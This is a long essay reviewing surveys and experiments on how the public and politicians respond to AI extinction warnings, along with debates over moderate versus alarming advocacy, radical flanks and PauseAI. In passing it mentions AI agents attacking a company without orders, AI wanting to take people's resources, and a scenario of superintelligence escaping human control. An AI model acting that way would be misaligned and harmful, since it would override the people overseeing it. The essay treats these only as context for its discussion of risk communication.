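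People give a very different answer when the question mentions AI. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters show them, and someone can want a danger to be a priority without thinking it likely. The British question had the opposite problem, because people who considered AI the fourth most likely cause couldn't choose it.

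A longer argument can change what people believe, at least right after they hear it. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares of MIRI surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

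Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people, whose average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

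The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was already far more worried than most people who study AI. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median estimate was 5%. There was also no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him. Forty of the 129 people who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase falls from 6.4 points to

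89 × 6.4 ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 points

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and he and Kestin didn't test a talk on jobs or fraud for comparison. Still, the newcomers' answers count against the idea that people recoil as soon as somebody raises the subject.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers responded to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter by arguing that such warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as the exploitation of workers. If they were right, an extinction warning could weaken support for rules that would help people now, whether or not it lowered existential risk.

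Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge that extinction warnings distract people from nearer harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a cause of immediate harm or a benefit to society. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, a result cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a tech founder's post on the forum LessWrong. Participants worried more about immediate harms whichever headlines they read.

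This is good evidence that concern about one danger doesn't crowd out concern about the other in a reader's mind. However, the critics also worried that extinction warnings would take news coverage and legislators' time, which are limited, away from present harms. Surveys can't test this, because respondents can call every danger very serious. Someone would have to track news coverage or legislation instead. California legislated on both kinds of harm in a single session, which suggests that the competition isn't very strong. The experiments also measured the effect of only a few headlines, and years of coverage might work differently.

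A smaller pilot by Noah Wilson found larger effects on concern. After reading about AI's catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about those risks and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked people to report how much their own views had changed, and many will say a text affected them when a researcher has just asked them to read it. Hoes and Gilardi compared groups who had read different headlines, which is much more reliable.

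### Has concern about losing control of AI fallen?

According to the LessWrong post, public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though warnings about extinction became more common. The post attributes this finding to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI and surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the same Seismic report but puts the figure at around 60% and describes it as steady. Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic.

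The two claims can't both be true if similar people were asked the same question. Seismic interviewed people in a single round in June 2025, which can't measure a change over two years. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier survey with different wording or a different sample. For example, if one pollster counts everyone who is at least slightly concerned about losing control of AI and another counts only people who pick it from a list of worries, concern can appear to halve even though nobody has changed their mind.

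The steady figure is a little more credible because Trippenbach and Scala are closer to the data, and because a collapse in concern would have helped their argument against building a public campaign on extinction. But they support the figure by citing a 2023 British government survey alongside Seismic's, so it isn't a proper trend either. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that answers depend heavily on how and when pollsters ask, and find that the field lacks high-quality studies that track opinion over time.

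The fall from 67% to 36% isn't evidence that extinction warnings backfire unless both figures turn out to come from the same question. Even a real fall could have other causes. For example, most people first used chatbots during those two years, and the chatbots mostly did them no harm. The Seismic survey also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how worried people are now.

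### Support for regulation and slower development

Most Americans support regulating AI. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, which the LessWrong post cites, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe.

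Polls in other countries have found similar views. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast and 46% think its risks outweigh its benefits. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, finds overwhelming support for more active regulation. Imogen Parker's *Great (public) expectations* (2025) contrasts the British public's wish for stricter, binding rules with the government's lighter approach. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which carried out some of the research she describes.

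Several of these organisations want more regulation, and their questions are easy to agree with. Gallup asked people to weigh safety against slower development, but didn't ask them to accept a specific loss. Someone who says yes may be imagining a few extra months of testing, and might reject a ten-year moratorium or a pause that China ignored. The polls are good evidence that a politician could publicly defend some slowing of AI, but poor evidence that voters would keep supporting a long pause once its drawbacks became serious.

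The dangers people name also depend on the question. The Safe AI Campaign found that Australians' main concerns are jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. But *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that when another survey asked Australians to choose the government's top three priorities for AI, more people chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes than anything else. At least a quarter chose preventing human extinction. People may worry most about their own jobs and still think that preventing a catastrophe is the government's responsibility. However, "catastrophic outcomes" could also include a power grid failure.

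Support is already so high that a campaign message has limited room to raise it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured how much a message about near-term harms can add. Their preregistered survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. The Province of Bolzano in Italy funded the work, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation paid one researcher's salary.

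Some participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one promised new jobs and higher productivity, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

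| Statement | Change in share who want politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The warning about jobs increased support for intervention by about a tenth but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they could no longer detect any effect on policy preferences.

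The experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that a message about near-term harms may persuade people without mobilising them. It didn't test a warning about extinction, so it can't show which kind of message is better.

### How highly voters rank AI

Voters can favour AI regulation in a poll without considering it when they vote. Seismic's 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

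AI seemed to matter much more to voters by the American midterm elections of November 2026, when more than half told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question named AI, which makes it easier to call it important, and combined it with data centres. According to the LessWrong post, Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Opponents complain mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. The exit poll therefore doesn't show how many of those voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many wanted cheaper power.

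### Which messages get people to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages to find out which would mobilise the most people. There were three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

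The test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they acted on them, although the researchers present these results as evidence of what drives people to act. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages at random and chose the most and least compelling. A message scored above zero if people chose it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and below zero if the reverse was true.

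This method ranks messages well because people have to choose between them instead of rating them all highly. But it doesn't measure the size of any message's effect. The ranking could be the same whether every message would persuade half its readers to contact their representative or none would persuade anyone.

People can also be wrong about what would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, they found the opposite, and urgent instructions alongside pictures of climate damage worked best. The ranking still has some value, but campaigners should check it against real behaviour before relying on it.

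Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject. A single message about AI as a bad therapist pulled the mental health theme's average from about zero to well below it. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way. The sponsors also matter, because Trippenbach and Scala's co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and the paper argues for campaigns on jobs and children.

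In their own focus groups, however, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. That would help explain why Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs didn't make people more willing to sign petitions.

### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested which harms from AI make people most willing to act. According to the LessWrong post, its preregistered trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

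The post gives the scores but not the formula behind them or the share of people who signed after reading about each harm. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted. Since the top score is exactly 100, the Lab may have expressed each result as a percentage of the highest one. Suppose the index compares how much each text increased petition signing, and 25% of people would have signed without reading anything. If 27% signed after reading about environmental harms, a score of 14 would mean that about 25.3% signed after reading about extinction. If 35% signed after reading about environmental harms, it would mean 26.4%. So the same score could reflect a gap of less than two percentage points or nearly nine.

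A gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The Lab planned to divide participants into eight groups, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly six points before anyone could confidently rule out chance.

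The Lab asked for $52,750 on Manifund for a project that included these experiments, though other money may have paid for the trial. Its other recent funders included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The Lab wanted to give AI safety campaigners advice they could use immediately, and a result that discouraged them from talking about extinction would not have flattered them.

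Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People also acted more readily when harm seemed immediate, or when it threatened others, especially people they felt responsible for. But the Lab couldn't randomly assign people to be angry. People already inclined to protest may get angry more easily, in which case making other people angry wouldn't lead them to protest.

The LessWrong post describes the same pattern outside the laboratory. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London in the largest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because travelling to a march takes far more effort than signing a petition. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence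 has about 134,000 signatures, although these came from around the world. The Pennsylvania petitioners were also opposing a single building near their homes, which they had a chance of stopping.

The 1,800 signatures are good evidence that local harms can mobilise people quickly. They are little evidence of whether the same people would support a limit on training frontier models, since that limit would not help their water supply.

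What people say they will do is a poor guide to what they do. Nearly 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The researchers had to put the link on the survey's final screen, after the questions. The figure was much higher in the British trial, perhaps because the Lab made signing easier or because people had become more worried about AI since 2024.

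Average responses can also hide the people a movement needs most. Suppose a warning about jobs gets 300 out of 1,000 people to sign a petition and two to volunteer every week, while a warning about extinction gets 100 signatures and ten weekly volunteers. The warning about jobs would do better in most message tests, but a small organisation might prefer the volunteers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people already working on AI safety mostly joined because of early warnings of mortal danger, but consider these people unusual. They may be, but even a small fraction of the public is a lot of people.

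### Why might extinction warnings fail to mobilise people?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", because nobody has tested them on AI warnings directly.

The explanation about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview, so they push the reminder away. Most of the studies behind it are about other topics. In the best-known one that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, judges who had just thought about their own death set a higher bail for a woman accused of prostitution. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues reported in *Many Labs 4* that a large group of laboratories had failed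 to reproduce another of the theory's classic results.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against this explanation. They measured public interest partly by Google searches, and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed low for years while searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news reports of teenagers' deaths. Those reports are also reminders of death, as are messages about weapons of mass destruction, which did better than the ones about extinction. If people avoided reminders of death in general, they should have avoided all of these.

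The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much stronger. If an AI ability doubles every four months, after two years and six doublings it will be 64 times its starting level. Someone who notices the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every four months will predict only seven times that level. Experiments since the 1970s have found this kind of error, even among educated people who know about the bias.

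This bias can't easily explain why the warning about extinction did worse than the one about jobs. Forecasts that AI will soon replace most workers depend on the same rapid progress, yet messages about jobs scored highest. People also don't need to extrapolate a curve to understand a sentence saying that AI could kill everyone. The bias might explain why a warning doesn't feel urgent, because it could make people think that superintelligence is further away than it is, and the British trial suggests that distant harms mobilise people less.

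Trippenbach and colleagues base their explanation about personal connection on memory research, which typically finds that people remember a word like "shy" better if they have been asked whether it describes them. Remembering a word is very different from writing to a senator, so research on climate change is more relevant. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) reports a test of 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Stressing social relevance worked best for getting people to share articles and petitions, which partly supports the explanation. But getting people to think about the future worked best for encouraging a broad range of action, including donating and volunteering, which suggests that a distant danger can motivate people if someone helps them imagine it.

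The LessWrong post describes this third barrier differently, as the lack of a hero, a victim or a survivor to root for. That idea doesn't come from Trippenbach and colleagues, and the post cites no study to support it. The idea also suggests a different remedy. A campaigner can make up for a missing personal connection by talking about the reader's own children, but if the problem is that extinction leaves people feeling powerless, the campaigner has to explain what could still prevent it.

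A simpler explanation is that many people think AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys that found this. A worker who sees a 50% chance of losing their job to AI and a 1% chance of extinction may reasonably find the message about jobs more compelling. More relatable wording won't do much to change that worker's mind, but evidence might, such as news of AI agents attacking a company without orders.

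An experiment could separate these explanations by giving three groups the same extinction warning, each with a different addition. One group would read about the July attack, another would see how quickly repeated doubling adds up, and the third would read about what extinction would mean for their own family. If the report of the attack increased petition signing most, disbelief would be the most likely obstacle. All the mobilisation studies described here took place before the attack, so repeating them unchanged would also be useful.

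### Why a private briefing is different

The extinction message does badly in public tests, but ControlAI may have succeeded with it in meetings with British politicians because a meeting gives a speaker much more time. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' test saw one or two sentences about extinction alongside three rival messages. Most people who hear that AI could kill everyone immediately object, for example that someone would switch it off. A speaker can answer that objection in a meeting, but an advertisement usually loses the reader at that point. The audience at Harvard had an hour with Soares, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most.

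Legislators also listen for different reasons than voters do. Governments plan for pandemics and nuclear accidents that will probably not happen in a given year, so a legislator can take a 5% chance of catastrophe seriously without feeling personally threatened. Acting on that risk is part of the job and may take only a signature or a question to a minister. A voter with the same worry has to find time after work and may doubt that one more letter will matter.

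Finally, a briefing can be useful even if it persuades only a few politicians, because a few are enough to propose a law. The 11 MPs who co-sponsored the British amendment on AI emergencies make up less than 2% of the House of Commons, whereas an election campaign has to persuade a much larger share of voters. But passing the amendment would take a majority of MPs, and most of them will want to know what their own voters care about.

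## Should advocates use moderate or alarming messages?

People who argue about whether AI warnings should be moderate or alarming often mean different things by those words. A message can be alarming because the advocate claims a large risk, sounds certain, uses a frightening or angry tone, or calls for a drastic policy. Advocates can change any one of these without changing the others.

### Four dimensions of a message

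The size of a risk depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. Confidence is how sure the speaker is of that estimate. Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, even if one thinks the true figure must be between 15% and 25% and the other wouldn't be surprised by 2% or 80%. Tone and policy can also vary independently. Before it began briefing politicians about extinction, ControlAI ran a frightening public campaign about a far smaller danger, warning that deepfakes "can steal your face, your voice, and your identity".

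| Message | Size of the risk | Confidence | Tone | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Extinction, with no probability given | Not stated | Calm | None |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Probable extinction if anyone builds superintelligence soon | High | Calm | Worldwide halt, possibly for decades |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Catastrophe, though good choices can make it very unlikely | Fairly high | Calm | US law with audits and a waiting period |
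| ControlAI on deepfakes | Fraud and sexual abuse | High | Frightening | Tighter rules on deepfakes |

Barnett and Scher make alarming claims and proposals in a calm tone. Someone who rejects their report may be reacting to the decades-long halt it proposes rather than to the word "extinction". If so, softer language about the danger wouldn't help.

### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares thinks listeners judge a frightening idea partly by how the speaker seems to feel about it, so an advocate who mentions extinction apologetically teaches them that the idea is embarrassing. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to state their real fears plainly, and to remind sceptics that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs share them. Advocates can still be polite, for example by telling a senator that they don't have to agree and offering to work together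 on other things in the meantime.

Much of Soares's advice is that advocates should start with the claim they are confident in. Most of them are sure that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of how to control it, and that this is reckless. But advocates spend a lot of time arguing with one another about whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90%, and when a politician asks how bad things look, they may convey that uncertainty instead.

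He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but they softened their message, and the boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe everyone out and that the process could start within three years.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agrees that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed. But he thinks it is usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're stupid, or take the speaker for an ideologue, and will feel less free to object. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI will matter enormously, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take people's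 resources. Soares replied that he doesn't want anyone to pretend a belief is obvious, so the two disagree less about manner than it first appears.

Shlegeris and Soares disagree more about how common the problem is. Shlegeris doesn't know anyone who sounds unsure in front of officials because of the argument over 25% and 90%, whereas Soares thinks most people he has watched speak to officials lack the courage of their convictions. Shlegeris also thinks the dinner shows which beliefs officials will accept but little about how to express them.

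Another commenter, who puts the risk nearer 25%, doesn't think they could honestly tell a politician that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". They argue that many ways of stopping it could make things much worse, just as Iranian leftists who helped bring down the Shah did not get the government they wanted. This is a good reason for advocates to specify which kind of stop they support, but it doesn't justify hiding their fear. A third commenter complains that people with this view often tell outsiders only that stopping is naive, leaving out that they would like to stop if someone could do it well.

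### How good is the evidence for courage?

Soares's other main evidence is the praise he and Yudkowsky collected for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even if those seven had been a random sample, the share of such professionals who would praise the book strongly could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%.

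The people who endorsed the book weren't a random sample, and other groups responded less favorably. Few of the celebrities who received a cold email replied. Most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately. The moderator who promoted the post on LessWrong found its argument only moderately convincing, since authors naturally look for the strongest lines to print on a cover. Nobody sent the same people a milder book, so we don't know whether they would have responded better or worse to one.

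A blunt message can win respect from people less pessimistic than its authors. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, though he thought it left out critical counterarguments. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who is very optimistic about what AI could achieve, found it depressing but "a much-needed missing piece".

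The book's title is more confident than the rest of the book, and readers disagree about whether it overclaims. *The title is reasonable* defends the title, but grants that people who try to reach the public are drawn to sensational claims. The essay adds that they are also drawn to reassuring ones, because nobody likes to hear that something major has to change. It also accepts that the title may have been a mistake if more optimistic people turn out to be right.

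### The case for restraint

Moderates argue that restraint wins advocates access, trust and laws. Legislators who repeat an adviser's claim in public risk their own reputations, so they will prefer advisers whose past claims have held up. They also need colleagues to vote for a bill, and every drastic clause gives some of those colleagues a reason to vote no.

Soares and a friend who helped to draft SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, drew opposite lessons from its defeat. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if the drafters had weakened it a little more. Soares thought politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who worried that AI regulation would put the US behind China, and J.D. Vance, who thought it would protect established companies from new ones, both of whom were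 treating AI as an ordinary industry. Soares also thinks people find it suspicious when someone who expects everyone to die asks for annual safety reports.

Shlegeris asks who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stricter, since AI companies and investors were already lobbying against it. Soares has no good answer, but his position doesn't entirely depend on one. He recalls telling the drafters at the time that a bill focused on extinction would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he admits this may be hindsight. So he was willing to give up some chance of a law for a better debate. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 would have made an AI takeover less likely, so he has more reason to mind losing it.

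Being explicit also doesn't remove a politician's other objections. Vance later read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence escapes human control. When an interviewer asked whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares is encouraged that Vance was at least discussing the real danger, though some of Soares's friends think it's a bad sign that Vance still seemed determined to race.

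The right amount of restraint may also change over time. A co-author of an AI report written mostly in 2023 recalls strong resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They think pushing harder would have backfired then but no longer would in 2025. Shlegeris credits this change almost entirely to more capable AI. Soares partly credits blunt advocates, and says congressional staff were already surprisingly receptive in the summer of 2023.

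Moderate messages can also keep allies. One reader of the tech founder's post thinks extinction risk is massively overblown but is seriously worried about smaller harms. They would join a movement against those harms but not one focused on extinction risk, because they believe such a movement helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are.

However, an advocate who makes the risk sound small can lose credibility. People who promote get-rich-quick schemes and conspiracy theories also argue that a tiny chance matters because the consequences would be enormous, and most listeners have learned to ignore this argument. An advocate who thinks the chance is 20% will usually do better to say so than to argue from tiny probabilities.

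In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety community*, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that the AI safety field has been too restrained and that for about a decade it has kept finding alternatives to telling the public and policymakers honestly about extinction. He blames people's fears, a taste for over-clever plans, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. He says that policy groups worried about respectability and told ControlAI that politicians wouldn't tolerate hearing about extinction, and that the signatures ControlAI later collected in Parliament proved them wrong.

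The signatures prove that much, but they don't show that ControlAI's approach does more good than quieter work. One critic points out that few signatories have made AI takeover one of their main issues, and that the House of Lords debates five to ten subjects every working day. Advisers who recommend better AI tests, or more money for government testing, might still be right.

Alfour replies that honesty matters whether or not it works, and that people working on AI policy who fear extinction should make that fear very clear. ControlAI hasn't always found this easy. It ran its early campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, partly to get funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called that campaign misleading because he thought it exaggerated the danger of deepfakes and relied on cherry-picked statistics. He also suspected its real purpose was to slow down AI. Alfour denies that the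 campaign misled anyone.

### Opening with nearer harms

The tech founder's post proposes, as a compromise, that campaigners start with harms people already care about and raise the risk of extinction later. For example, a parent worried about their child's chatbot might learn why nobody can make it reliably safe, and then see what this implies for more powerful systems. Independent testing and incident reporting would help with both kinds of danger. Organised voters would push for rules, which experts would write.

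The author concedes that nobody has shown that people drawn in by a moderate message will go on to accept a more alarming one. Some may drop out at each stage. Suppose a campaign about chatbots attracts 1,000 parents, 30% of them stay to hear about loss of control, and 30% of those come to support limits on frontier training, the policy the organisers most want. The campaign ends with 90 supporters of those limits. A campaign that began with extinction and attracted only 100 people might end with about as many, and sooner. But the first campaign would also have reached 910 other parents who might support testing and incident reporting, which could matter more to a legislator.

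Campaigners also have to mention their larger fear early enough for people to decide whether they still want to help. If they wait until parents have given up a year of weekends, some will reasonably feel that the campaign used them.

### Can radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable?

Advocates may not all need the same message. If one group demands a worldwide halt, another group's request for audits could look like a sensible compromise. Researchers call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank, and they call those groups' influence on support for the moderates the radical flank effect.

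The idea that radicals can help moderates comes partly from the American civil rights movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that white donors gave more money to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as more radical groups became prominent. But history alone can't establish that the radicals caused the increase, because radicals may become more extreme to stand out when moderates are already winning support.

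For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group wanted either kinder farms or an end to all use of animals. Its methods were either peaceful demonstrations or blocking traffic, throwing animal blood and entrails onto streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocating violence. Average support for the second, moderate group was as follows:

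| What the first group wanted | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Kinder farms | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| No use of animals | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Overall, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25. Radical demands did not significantly change that support, but they made people identify slightly more with the moderates. In the second experiment, on climate groups, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to attend their events or sign their petitions from 48.9 to 53.1.

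These effects are small. If we picked one person at random who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more strongly only about 54% of the time. In the first experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained. Radical demands cut it from 4.46 to 2.53.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) used invented newspaper articles about environmental protests to test how violent tactics affect support for protest groups. Among 485 people in Britain, the presence of a violent group increased support for a peaceful one. Among 455 Americans, the peaceful group gained no clear benefit, but the violent group lost support when people could compare it with a peaceful one. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly.

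Studies of real protests have similarly mixed results. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protests found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

### When the radical flank effect reverses

The moderates may benefit only briefly, and only among people who are not already hostile. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. To isolate the effect of the radicals, it compared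 the effect of Last Generation coverage with that of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

| Where people expressed views of Fridays for Future | After more coverage of Last Generation in the past 30 days | As coverage of Last Generation built up over the years |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | More favourable | No difference |
| Comments on left-leaning sites | More favourable | Less favourable |
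| Comments on right-leaning sites | Less favourable | No difference |

People who comment on news sites are not typical citizens, but the pattern suggests a limit to the laboratory experiments. Simpson and colleagues had participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes a contrast easy to notice. The researchers acknowledge that people may lump the groups together when more time passes between reading about one and the other.

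Violence is the clearest risk for a protest movement. Dasch and colleagues cite research linking violent protests against racism in the US to more white votes for Republicans, and environmental sabotage to fewer votes for Green candidates nearby. A riot in Barcelona also reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. Radical protest can also provoke new restrictions on protest. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries have introduced stricter protest laws in response to climate activism.

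Opponents can also reverse the effect by associating moderates with radicals, and moderates can resist this by criticising the radicals. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained public support when they distanced themselves from radical ones. AI safety groups may find this harder because they often share staff, funders and ideas, and their opponents already accuse them of coordinating.

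### PauseAI's protests

PauseAI has radical demands but moderate tactics. It wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems, and it campaigns through peaceful protests, local chapters and contact with elected representatives. In Simpson and colleagues' experiment, radical demands without radical tactics did little to increase support for moderate groups. PauseAI's marches may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as recruiting volunteers, but this research gives little reason to expect them to make audits more popular. Another group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which is closer to the radical tactics that had an effect.

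Demands that might become law can help moderates in another way. In 2018 California's legislature passed a privacy law within about a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot, where voters could have approved it. Politicians and companies accepted the milder law because the alternative was worse for them, and public opinion of the campaigners mattered little. A worldwide AI pause is currently too unlikely to be much of a threat, but local opposition to data centres is more credible. According to the tech founder's post, it held up more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and companies might accept some regulation to end it.

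Even a successful division of labour could disappoint PauseAI's members. Their protests might help another group pass a law requiring audits, but audits might not prevent the extinction the members fear.

Critics of PauseAI say it draws small crowds and focuses on the harm that mobilises the public least. A more serious worry is that a few people who hear that AI will kill everyone may turn to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a man linked to an attack in 2026 had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional crusade against thinking machines. PauseAI condemned the attack "and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The article suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of technical people warning about existential risk too soon.

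An organisation can't control everyone who joins a public chat, and 34 messages don't show that PauseAI encouraged the man. But anyone who warns a large audience about extinction has to consider the most unstable people in it. Campaigners can explain that violence is wrong and that it would also fail, because it would discredit the people trying to pass laws and wouldn't stop the other labs.

Supporters of explicit warnings also disagree about how harshly to treat the people who build AI. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, wants campaigners to stigmatise them morally, as earlier movements did with slavery and landmines. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that radicals often delay the causes they support. Another commenter noted that most lab employees are ordinary people or sincere idealists, so anyone who has met them will distrust a campaigner who calls them evil. Campaigners can condemn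 what the labs are doing without calling the employees evil. They may also need those employees, since many signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Asking before or after a warning shot

Some people who want a pause would rather not ask for one yet. They worry that an early demand will fail and use up the goodwill and attention that advocates will need when a warning shot makes a pause possible. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough, and recommends preparing plans and organisations for the moment after a disaster.

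Suppose a pause has a 2% chance of passing now and a 20% chance after a warning shot, and that a suitable warning shot has a 50% chance of happening in time. Waiting gives a 10% chance of a pause. If campaigners ask now and ask again later, and L is their chance of success after the warning shot, their total chance is

2% + 98% × 50% × L

which equals 10% when L is about 16%. Asking early is therefore a mistake only if it cuts the later chance from 20% to below 16%. If early campaigning instead raises the later chance to 25%, because more legislators understand the problem and someone has drafted a bill, the total rises to about 14%.

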